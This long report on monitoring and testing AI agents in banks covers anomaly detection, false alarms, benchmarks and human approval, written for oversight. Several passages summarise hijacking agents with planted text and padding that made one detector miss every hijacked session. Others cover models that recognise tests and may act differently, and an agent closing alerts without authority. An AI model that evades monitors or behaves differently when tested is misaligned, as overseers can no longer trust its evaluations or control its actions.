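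Those figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. More than 60% of the runs were anomalous. The detectors also received the number of steps and the number of distinct steps in each run, which together nearly showed whether the agent had repeated itself. The anomalies they missed tended to be short runs in which the agent took the wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. An agent that closes an alert after reading only the score would produce a run much like these.

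### Language models as reviewers

A language model can instead read the whole trajectory and judge whether it makes sense for the task. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this on 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. They made the other half by planting an error in a normal trajectory and having a model continue from there. The errors included flawed reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on with a task that had become impossible. The trained model found 82.5% of the anomalies, and 82.9% of its alarms were correct. It correctly identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, which matters because a human reviewer would otherwise have to read the whole session. Untrained models of similar size identified the faulty step less than 10% of the time, and one of them missed more than 70% of the anomalies.

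Reviewers can also fail when the text of a session doesn't show how it ended. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines simulated airline and retail agents that stopped before the task was done but still gave a fluent, polite answer. A language model that had not been trained to detect failures classified 99% of the runs as failed, and its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of the database, which the conversation did not reveal. A bank should therefore give the reviewer the recorded state changes as well as the conversation.

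Naagarajan and Streif did better by using the activations of the agent's model, which are the numbers it computes internally. They recorded these before each action, measured how far each step lay from the average in successful runs, and scored each run by its furthest step. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A similar comparison of the runs' text gave only 55%. But a bank that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot see the activations.

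Human reviewers disagree about what counts as an anomaly. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of 31,264 agent trajectories, two people labelled the same 300 and agreed on 92.7% of them. They disagreed on the other 22, nearly as many as the 25 anomalies in the final labels.

### How far the results carry over

None of these studies measured detection on a live financial deployment. The stock-market assistant was a test system. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned rules from normal runs and tested them against staged attacks inside a technology company, but its main data covered healthcare and procurement. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark for agents that spend money, comes closest. Srivastava and Paul, who work at the company Gordon AI, generated its 20 classes of fraud from summary statistics of real production data.

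There is good reason to doubt that results on synthetic data would hold in a bank. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on synthetic sessions from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. In some sessions, planted text had redirected the agent. One detector separated hijacked from harmless sessions almost perfectly, but it had learned the wording of the templates that produced the data, such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. On a second benchmark, which also includes banking tasks, none of the five did better than chance.

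AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, generalised much better. It was not trained on either benchmark, yet on the second it scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 93% of the time. On the synthetic sessions, it flagged 85% of the hijacked ones but also raised many false alarms, flagging 22% of the others.

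An attacker may also be able to evade detection. In the synthetic data, tool results tended to be shorter in hijacked sessions, and several detectors relied on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, one sequence model went from catching 68% of hijacked sessions to catching none. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.

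### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank's agents run 100,000 sessions a month, of which 10 contain a breach. A detector catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. That gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 112 is real. In general, if π is the share of sessions with a breach, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

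π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

The false-alarm rate affects the result most because it applies to nearly every session. A perfect detection rate would add only one true alert to the 1,009. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 11,000.

This problem doesn't show up in published tests because they contain far too many anomalies. In the 11 detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. In Advani's test, 94% of the network's alarms were right. With the same error rates and the bank's 10 breaches, it would raise about 9 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so only 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

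A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of harmless ones that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, between 4% and 12% of its alerts would be real, depending on that mix. Fraud work produces many of the harder sessions, because investigating an unusual case often requires an agent to act in unusual ways.

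A detector with so many false alarms can still be worth running. At ten minutes per alert, the bank spends 168 hours reviewing the 1,009 alerts, or about 19 hours for each breach it finds. That might be worthwhile for finding misdirected transfers of $300,000, but not for very small payments. Srivastava and Paul measured a median payment of $0.007 and put the cost of one human review at 143 times that amount, or about $1.

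Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank sessions for review. The bank can then decide how many hours to spend on review and start with the highest scores. It can also run a second check on the sessions the detector flags. If that check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model that also reacts to rare tool calls will flag many of the same legitimate sessions. A search for a link between the customer in the alert and the one whose file the agent opened adds new information.

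Automatically blocking every anomaly would be a bad idea at these rates, but ignoring the alerts is also dangerous, as Knight Capital's unread emails showed.

### Drift, updates and shared faults

A detector that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow changes. Suppose a bank's triage agent closes 70% of its alerts, and the share rises by one percentage point a week. The bank compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alarm if the difference is more than five points. The difference settles at 2.5 points, so the alarm never sounds. After 20 weeks the agent is closing 90% of its alerts. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in security monitoring, where abnormal behaviour that persists becomes part of the baseline. If the bank had also kept the original 70% as a fixed reference, the alarm would have sounded in week six. A fixed reference eventually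 goes out of date, so somebody has to decide when to replace it and record why.

Tests of drift monitors can make detecting drift look easier than it is. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a perfect result on 17 simulated agents, but the seven that drifted did so by 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold. Real drift can be smaller and harder to explain. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports on an agent in production and finds that most of the measured movement in its evaluation index occurred between test batches with no logged software release in between. Somebody may have changed the agent's settings or prompts outside the system that logs releases. A bank that looks for drift only after an announced update could miss such changes.

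An update to the model can make every session suddenly look unusual. Naagarajan and Streif found that their baseline no longer worked after the agent changed. New tools can have a similar effect. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a sequence model that had learned to rely on them, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, but this prepares the detector only for unfamiliar tools.

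Many alerts after an update show that the agent has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The bank can prepare by running the new version on old cases in a test copy of its systems and building a new baseline from the sessions staff judge sound. This need not take many sessions. Naagarajan and Streif's method was stable with as few as five trusted runs, although a bank's cases are probably more varied than their airline and retail tasks. Until the new baseline is ready, the bank must rely more on rule checks and human approval.

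A baseline can also contain the fault from the start. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that verified the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The documents the agents consulted still included an outdated policy, so they kept demanding checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal auditors found the error. A detector trained on those sessions would have treated the unnecessary checks as normal, and might have flagged an agent that correctly skipped one. Naagarajan and Streif's detector remained useful when about 30% of the runs in its baseline were unlabelled failures, but if the same fault affects nearly every session, only a comparison with something outside the baseline, such as the current policy, will expose it.

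Comparing an agent with copies of itself doesn't reveal errors that all the copies share. Suppose a bank runs 200 copies of its triage agent, and all of them read a customer's yearly income as monthly. Large payments then seem affordable, and every copy closes alerts that it should escalate, so none stands out. Comparing the copies would find a single one with the wrong credentials, but to find a shared error the bank needs to compare them with human investigators, say, or an agent built on another model, working on a sample of the same alerts.

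### Recognising customers' own agents

Banks have long looked for anomalies in their customers' behaviour too, and some of their tools treat signs of automation as signs of fraud. These tools look at typing rhythm and mouse movements, and may block a transaction that seems to come from a bot, according to Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders' Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*. This made sense when few honest customers used bots, but now the bot may be an AI agent that a customer has asked to shop for her.

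Suppose bots make half of all fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Bot-like behaviour is then 50 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. If honest customers start using agents for 20% of their payments, the ratio falls to 2.5, and a bank that still blocks every bot rejects a fifth of honest payments. Agent use has begun to grow from a low level. The retailer John Lewis said that the share of searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

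Agents also remove some of the evidence that fraud checks have relied on. A bank or shop may recognise a customer by her phone and location, but The Paypers' *AI, agentic commerce and the future of fraud teams* notes that both signals may vanish if she never visits the site herself. Her agent may run in a data centre in another country and use the same software as thousands of other customers' agents. Many honest purchases would then look alike and could be mistaken for a coordinated attack.

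Banks and card networks are trying to establish which agent is acting and for whom. Signed payment mandates are one way to do this. An executive at J.P. Morgan told Banker & Tradesman that systems built to recognise human patterns must now verify agents and detect when they behave abnormally. The infrastructure company Rain has formed an Agentic Payments Alliance, whose members include Visa and Mastercard, to standardise matters such as authorisation. Some banks are also testing a lower-tech measure, in which a trusted contact the customer has named can confirm a suspicious transaction.

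In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published proposals for purchases by AI agents, including a rule that the parties to a transaction must disclose when an agent is involved. *Když AI nakoupí špatně, kdo vrátí peníze?*, a Czech report on the proposals from volny.centrum.cz, mentions that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping assistant, objecting among other things that it did not identify itself clearly enough.

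If agents identified themselves, a bank could compare each agent with other agents, which is a much better baseline than human typing. But a criminal's software can also claim to be a customer's agent, so the bank needs proof that it acts for the customer. Even a properly identified agent can fall for a scam, and the six banks warn that fraudsters may target the agent instead of the person.

A genuine seller may also cheat. In 6 of Srivastava and Paul's 20 classes of fraud, the other party is who it claims to be. A seller might deliver a real service from the correct account but charge too much for it, which no identity check would reveal. To detect this, the bank or the agent's provider would have to compare the price with what the customer or others had paid for the same service.

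## How much testing supports a claim of reliability

Rule checks and anomaly detectors examine what an agent does once it is at work. Before a bank lets an agent close alerts, it also needs tests to predict how the agent will behave. The bank wants to support the claim that the agent is reliable, meaning that it stays within stated bounds, under stated conditions, for a stated period. For the triage agent, the claim might be that, with its current model and tools, it will close no retail alert with a score of 20 or more during the next month.

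Average task success doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its mandate. Suppose two agents each handle 950 of 1,000 test alerts correctly. The first escalates the other 50 needlessly, which takes up some of the analysts' time, while the second closes them without the authority to do so. Both agents score 95%, but only the first stayed within its mandate.

### What repeated runs can show

A language model's output varies between runs, so an agent that handles a case correctly once may get it wrong the next time. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

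That figure holds for eight different alerts drawn at random, whatever causes the failures, but for eight runs on the same alert it depends on how the failures are spread across alerts. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing each time it handles any alert, it will get all eight runs right for 66% of alerts. If it always fails on the 5% of alerts that involve joint accounts and always succeeds on the rest, it will get all eight runs right for 95% of alerts. The bank can send the joint-account alerts to people. If the failures are random, it can run each alert twice and escalate when the answers differ, although this misses cases where both runs make the same mistake.

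The most harmful failures should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. If an agent fails at a rate p, the probability that it completes n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for small p is roughly 3/n.

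| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If the agent fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the bank needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

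The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble the agent's future work, and that the scoring detects every failure. If a bank runs the same 100 alerts 3,000 times each and the agent handles them correctly every time, the bank can still say only that the agent probably fails on no more than about 3% of alerts in general, because the repeats add evidence only about those 100 alerts. If the scoring detects only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

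Scoring the runs is often the most work. Software can check 300,000 runs for a forbidden look-up, but it can't reliably decide whether each closure was sensible. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each one, scoring takes 50,000 hours. Making a dangerous action impossible usually takes less work than showing by testing that it is rare. A bank that removes the triage agent's access to other customers' accounts can concentrate on testing whether the restriction works.

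### Benchmarks in which agents must follow a policy

Published benchmarks give a bank a starting point. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a format that several later benchmarks use, in which an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools that change a database. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one. The paper acknowledges that an agent can reach the correct result and still break the policy, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

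*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the format to banking with a test called τ-Banking. Its 97 tasks include replacing lost cards, disputing transactions and opening accounts. The policies are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. The agent also has to find some of its tools by reading about them. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, so the agent must settle the dispute first, but many agents follow the order of her request. In another, a customer says the bank has approved all his disputes, and many agents credit his account without checking.

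In results Shi and colleagues published in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. No agent succeeded on all four attempts for more than 13.4% of the tasks. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best single-attempt score rose only to 39.7% when the researchers supplied exactly the documents needed.

The repeated runs also show why the independence assumption matters. The model that solved 13.4% of tasks four times in a row had a single-attempt score of 24.7% in the same set-up. If every task had been equally hard, the four-in-a-row figure would have been only 0.247⁴, or 0.4%. It was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

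Scores have since roughly doubled. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which compares newer models on tasks from the same framework, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Some of the increase may be due to differences in the set-up. These averages don't show how often a model would solve the same task four times in a row.

τ-Banking mostly measures whether an agent can serve honest customers. The simulated customers also write more clearly and consistently than many real ones. In a check of 194 conversations, the simulated customer made a mistake in 4 that could have prevented even a perfect agent from succeeding. At that rate, about 2%, the test can distinguish a poor agent from a good one, but it cannot verify that an agent fails only once in a thousand cases.

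*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reuses the banking environment but replaces the honest customer with a fraudster. An agent can fail by acting on an otherwise acceptable request after the caller has given grounds for suspicion, so a language model judges the whole conversation, including whether the agent recognised the fraud and gave the right reason for any escalation. Four agents each handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 published tasks securely. Each agent attempted each task only once, and with so few tasks the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Every published task is an attack, so the scores don't show how many honest customers the agents would turn away. Pai and Xian work for a software vendor.

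In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of financial work, including lending, insurance and money-laundering controls. They built 31 scenarios from regulatory cases and ran 856 attacks on agents based on ten models. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. All ten models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

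In FinVault, Yang and colleagues tested two similar models with eight attacks on each of 107 vulnerabilities. Attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly less often against Claude Haiku 4.5. But at least one attack worked on 26% of the vulnerabilities with Haiku, compared with 21% with Sonnet. Haiku therefore had more weak points despite its lower average, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. FinVault also counts every successful attack equally, whether it exposes one address or approves a large fraudulent loan.

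FinVault includes 107 legitimate requests to measure how often defences flag such requests by mistake. The best of three safety filters detected 61% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the legitimate requests. A bank that relied on this filter would miss many attacks and obstruct a large share of its ordinary business.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

A benchmark tests an agent with policies, tools and customers that differ from those of the bank that will use it. Testing in a copy of the bank's own systems is more realistic, but even a good copy may lack the slow databases, contradictory files and absent analysts of ordinary work. Hsu and colleagues recommend that every result come with a description of how the test differed from the real deployment, including differences in data, permissions, response times and customers. They also recommend testing with failed tools,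 conflicting instructions and delayed handoffs.

After a model update, even 300,000 clean runs are evidence only about the old version. The bank can rerun a smaller set of cases on the new one, but 3,000 clean runs would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Tests of unchanged parts, such as a credential that cannot move money, remain useful. Hsu and colleagues do not settle which changes need a full retest rather than a partial one.

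A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. For a random pair with one transcript from each group, the models rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Many of the real transcripts came from coding sessions, so the results may differ for banking.

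Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were in a test. This measures how well models can recognize a test, not how often they consider the question unprompted, which some do frequently. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and received higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in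 Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were in a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

An agent that recognises a test may become more careful, or less careful if it infers that no real money will move, so a bank cannot correct for this by taking a fixed amount off the score. The bank would do better to make its tests resemble real work by using its own past alerts in their original format. It can then ask the agent's model to tell the test transcripts from real ones. Accuracy near 50% would be reassuring, although Li and colleagues note that nobody has established whether models answer such questions honestly.

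### Testing the person who approves

In the cautious version of alert triage, an analyst approves every recommendation. The bank's claim of reliability then depends on both the analyst and the agent, so the bank should test both. The analyst's approval is a real check if she would have stopped a wrong recommendation. To do that, she needs the relevant evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse.

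Hsu and colleagues suggest checking the log for signs of substantive approval, such as how long analysts take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest checking whether the screen shows the specific account or payment affected and the consequences of approving. If a narrative takes two minutes to read and most approvals take six seconds, the analysts are not reading it. But a long delay may only mean that an analyst was away from the screen, and a low rejection rate may mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Even a perfect analyst would reject only 1% of proposals if only 1% were wrong.

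To resolve this ambiguity, the bank can seed the queue with proposals it knows are wrong, such as a recommendation to close an alert based on an invoice whose amounts do not match the payments. If an analyst approves one, the software intercepts the approval before it takes effect.

Suppose analysts catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, a rate of 70%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

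(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the observed rate, n the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. With r = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. If the agent makes 50 wrong proposals a month, the analysts could be letting through anything from about 7 to 26 of them. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

These figures hold only if the seeded errors are independent and typical of the agent's real ones. One careless analyst could account for all six misses, so the bank should also look at the results by person and shift. The catch rate will be too high if the seeded errors are more obvious than real ones, and it can be too high if they are more frequent. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the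 images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a bank seeds errors in a tenth of its queue, its analysts may therefore be more alert during the test than usual.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, suggest that a catch rate as low as 70% would not be surprising. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

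Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The size of the effect may be different in a bank, since reading a mammogram is different from reading a case file. But an analyst who reads the agent's persuasive narrative before looking at the payments is in a similar position.

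This also means that a bank can't just multiply the error rates of agent and analyst, because the cases that mislead the agent may also mislead the analyst. The roofer's forged invoice could deceive both. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the analyst misses 30% of errors, the rate of uncaught errors may therefore be higher than the 0.3% that multiplying gives. The analyst may also become less vigilant as the agent improves and there are fewer errors to find, so the bank should repeat the test.

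Hsu and colleagues note that thresholds for these measures still need testing in real workplaces. They also want protections for staff, since managers could use the results to punish people. Punishment would be unfair to analysts whose workload gives them thirty seconds per case. It could also defeat the purpose of the test if analysts started rejecting good proposals to be safe.

### Citigroup's overridden warnings

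A trading error at Citigroup's London-based securities business shows that a firm can gain very little from asking for a person's confirmation. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an input error and created one worth $444 billion. The firm's systems blocked $255 billion of it and sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that would sell the shares over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

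The Financial Conduct Authority found in May 2024 that the trader had received a pop-up warning containing 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible unless he scrolled down. He could override the warnings without reading the rest. The regulator also criticised the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole basket, and found that the firm's monitoring escalated the problem too slowly. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

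The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the order, but the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. A seeded test could have exposed this weakness, for example by giving traders an impossibly large order in a training system and recording how many overrode the warnings. A single line comparing the intended $58 million with the actual $444 billion would probably have been more useful than 711 messages. An advice agent's client could similarly overlook a wrong amount if her approval screen puts it below ten pages of disclosures.

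### Who ran the tests

Hsu and colleagues propose the Agent Reliability Profile, a form in which firms state what an agent may do. It has three levels of assurance. At Level 1, "asserted", the firm compiles its documents and settings but runs no tests. If a policy gives the agent read-only access but the agent's credential allows changes, a Level 1 Profile should record the conflict. At Level 2, "validated", the firm tests the running agent in its own environment and can find out what the credential permits. At Level 3, "verified", a qualified outsider runs the same tests and signs the report.

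The levels apply separately to the agent's autonomy, domain, actions and controls, and the lowest of the four becomes the headline level:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose an outside firm has tested the triage agent's permissions and controls, and the bank has tested how the agent handles cases outside its domain, but nobody has checked whether analysts read its recommendations. Permissions and controls are then at level 3, domain is at level 2, and autonomy is at level 1. The headline level is the lowest of the four, so it is 1. This rule prevents a firm from paying for independent tests of the easy parts and advertising the whole agent as verified. The autonomy level will often be the hardest to raise, because even an independent assessor needs the firm's own approval logs to judge how carefully people review the agent's work.

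Agents that an outsider has tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios get a separate label. The label lets a customer or supervisor compare firms, but it does not affect the headline level because it adds no assurance about how an agent behaves in a particular bank.

The level also doesn't show how much testing took place. An independent assessor who sees 100 runs without a failure can exclude a failure rate above 3%, while a bank that tests its own agent 300,000 times may have much stronger evidence about rare failures. Hsu and colleagues require test plans to specify the number of runs but don't say how many are enough. Anyone relying on a Profile should therefore check the number of runs as well as the level.

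Hsu and colleagues list eight limitations of their proposal. A Profile describes an agent at one moment, although agents change. Test environments omit some of the complexity of real work. The two lower levels rely on firms to assess themselves, and both firms and vendors have reasons to classify their agents favourably. The measures of human approval need calibration, and the categories of use, action and control continual maintenance. A Profile doesn't cover fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance or cybersecurity, so an advice agent could have an excellent Profile and still treat some clients unfairly. A mistaken claim about a shared platform undermines the Profile of every agent built on it.

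### Whether to require an independent assessor

A bank that tests its own agent chooses the cases, scores the answers and decides whether the results are good enough, often after it has announced a launch date. An outsider has less to lose from a bad result and may try cases that the bank's staff did not think of. Clients and other banks have little reason to trust a report whose tests they can't inspect.

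Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small banks. If a supplier updates its model every month and each update voids the Profile, one agent could need twelve assessments a year. To reduce the cost, Hsu and colleagues would have an assessor verify a shared platform once and apply the result to the agents built on it. This works for common controls, such as a ban on moving money, but it doesn't test whether a particular agent sends the right alerts to a person.

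Confidentiality makes outside testing even harder. The best test cases for alert triage are real customer files, some of which led to suspicious-activity reports that the bank must keep secret. The assessor could work inside the bank, which protects the files but costs more, or use invented cases, which are safer but less realistic. Hsu and colleagues have not settled whether the evidence should be sent to the assessor or examined where it is held.

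An outside assessor who depends on the bank for future work may not be very independent. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The result supports similar rules for assessors of AI agents, though it cannot show which change mattered most.

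Requiring an outside assessor for every agent would be wasteful. The FSB's consultation draft recommends performance testing and human oversight in proportion to the importance and risk of each use, and the same principle is sensible for outside assessment. A bank can reasonably do its own testing of an agent that only drafts narratives for analysts. The case for outside testing is much stronger if an agent closes alerts or places clients' orders without approval.

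Even then, the assessor does not need to repeat all the tests. Suppose a bank reports 3,000 clean runs but has wrongly scored 5% of them as successes. An assessor who selects 60 of those runs at random and scores them correctly has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. That is enough to show that the bank's evidence is unreliable, although 60 runs are far too few to establish that the agent rarely fails.

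## Fraud detection: checking the decision to close an alert

Testing an agent on fraud alerts requires someone to decide which answers were right, and "right" can refer to the truth about the payments or to the agent's disposition of the alert. The truth about the payments includes, for example, whether the 79-year-old's $7,600 went to a roofer or to a thief. The disposition is the outcome the agent chooses, usually to close the alert, keep watching the customer or escalate. A disposition is correct if a competent investigator applying the bank's standards would have chosen it on the evidence available at the time, including evidence the agent could have looked up but did not.

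A correct disposition can still let a thief keep the money, as with the roofer's forged invoice. Escalating a suspicious pattern can also be correct even if the customer turns out to be innocent, because US banks have to report activity they have reason to suspect, whether or not they can prove a crime. To judge the agent, the bank needs to know which dispositions were correct. It also needs to know what actually happened so that it can measure how much crime gets past it.

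### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a bank blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it would have been fraud. Banks seldom reopen closed alerts. A fraud victim may complain later, but laundered money seldom has an owner watching the account. If the bank files a suspicious-activity report, it rarely hears whether the police followed up and hardly ever gets a court's verdict.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded answer for a case, and here an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Bail is the usual example, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned for trial.

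*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in terms of probabilities. Let Y = 1 mean that a case is fraud, X be the information about it, and D = 1 be a decision that lets somebody observe the outcome. The bank wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), but its records give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). Suppose analysts escalate 100 of 1,000 similar alerts and confirm fraud in 60. The records then show a fraud rate of 60%, which excludes the 900 alerts the analysts closed. If 5% of those were fraud, the analysts missed 45 cases and the true rate across all 1,000 alerts is 10.5%.

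The cases that lack labels differ between payment fraud and money laundering. In card and transfer fraud, *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) points out that missed fraud comes to light after the payment settles, but a wrongful block prevents the bank from seeing that it was wrong. In money laundering, the bank investigates the cases it escalates, so it learns which of those were false alarms but not whether it should have closed the others.

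A decision can also change the outcome, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls an intervention effect. If an analyst phones the 79-year-old and she stops paying a fraudster, the bank records no loss. Anyone who later takes this to mean the payments were harmless will wrongly count the alert as a false alarm.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves this by constructing two scenarios with identical records up to today, one where every automated decision still awaiting its outcome is right and one where every such decision is wrong. The bank therefore has to assume something about how the cases it cannot see relate to the ones it has checked.

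Comparing analysts can help estimate how much fraud was missed in closed alerts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. Suppose a bank assigns alerts to two analysts at random. The stricter one escalates more alerts and finds 30 real cases per 1,000, while the other finds 20. Since both had similar alerts, the second analyst probably missed about 10 cases per 1,000 that the stricter one would have found. The comparison doesn't reveal cases that both analysts would miss.

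### Reports that arrive late

Even the labels that do arrive take time. Cardholders often notice a strange charge within days, but a victim of an investment scam may believe her profits are real for a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes waiting periods of 120 days or more as common when payment firms evaluate their fraud models. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a fraud gets its label when somebody reports it, but most genuine payments get theirs only because a set period has passed without a complaint.

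A bank that scores its agent too early will therefore count missed fraud as correct closures. Suppose 40% of victims report within 30 days, and the bank has heard of 12 frauds among a batch of alerts closed a month ago. A better estimate of the total is 12 / 0.4, or 30. The bank can take the 40% from older cases, but only if it has waited long enough for late reports to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment-risk models, measures reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026 using labels received by 26 October. Reports that take a year are missing from that data, so the delays look shorter than they are.

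Late labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detector flagged accounts that were not on a platform's list of known fraudsters, so they would have counted as false alarms on the day of the test. The platform later banned many of them in other fraud cases.

### Why agreement with past analysts is a poor target

A bank's one large source of labels is its own analysts' past decisions. A high rate of agreement with those decisions doesn't show that an agent can tell which alerts to close. If the analysts closed 95% of alerts, an agent that closes every alert agrees with them 95% of the time.

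Even if the bank corrected for this, agreement would be a weak measure because it measures how well the agent imitates the analysts. Suppose the analysts missed 30% of the real cases. An agent that copied them perfectly would score 100% and miss the same 30%, while an agent that found one of those cases would score lower for it. Agreement is still somewhat useful during a trial, because the bank can use disagreements to choose which cases to look at again, but somebody then has to work out who was right.

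Vendors often recommend "golden datasets", curated collections of cases with reference answers. Lina Fabri of the software vendor ThetaRay does so in Retail Banker International. The quality of these datasets depends on how the bank chose the answers. If the bank copied the answers from old case files, the agent is again being compared with past analysts.

### Five ways to look for missed cases

The most direct check is a blind second review. The bank draws closed alerts at random and gives them to experienced investigators who see the evidence but not the agent's decision or narrative. It should mix in some escalated alerts, or the reviewers will know that the agent closed every alert they see. This check misses any fraud that the evidence doesn't reveal, such as a good forgery, and any pattern that neither the agent nor the reviewers recognise.

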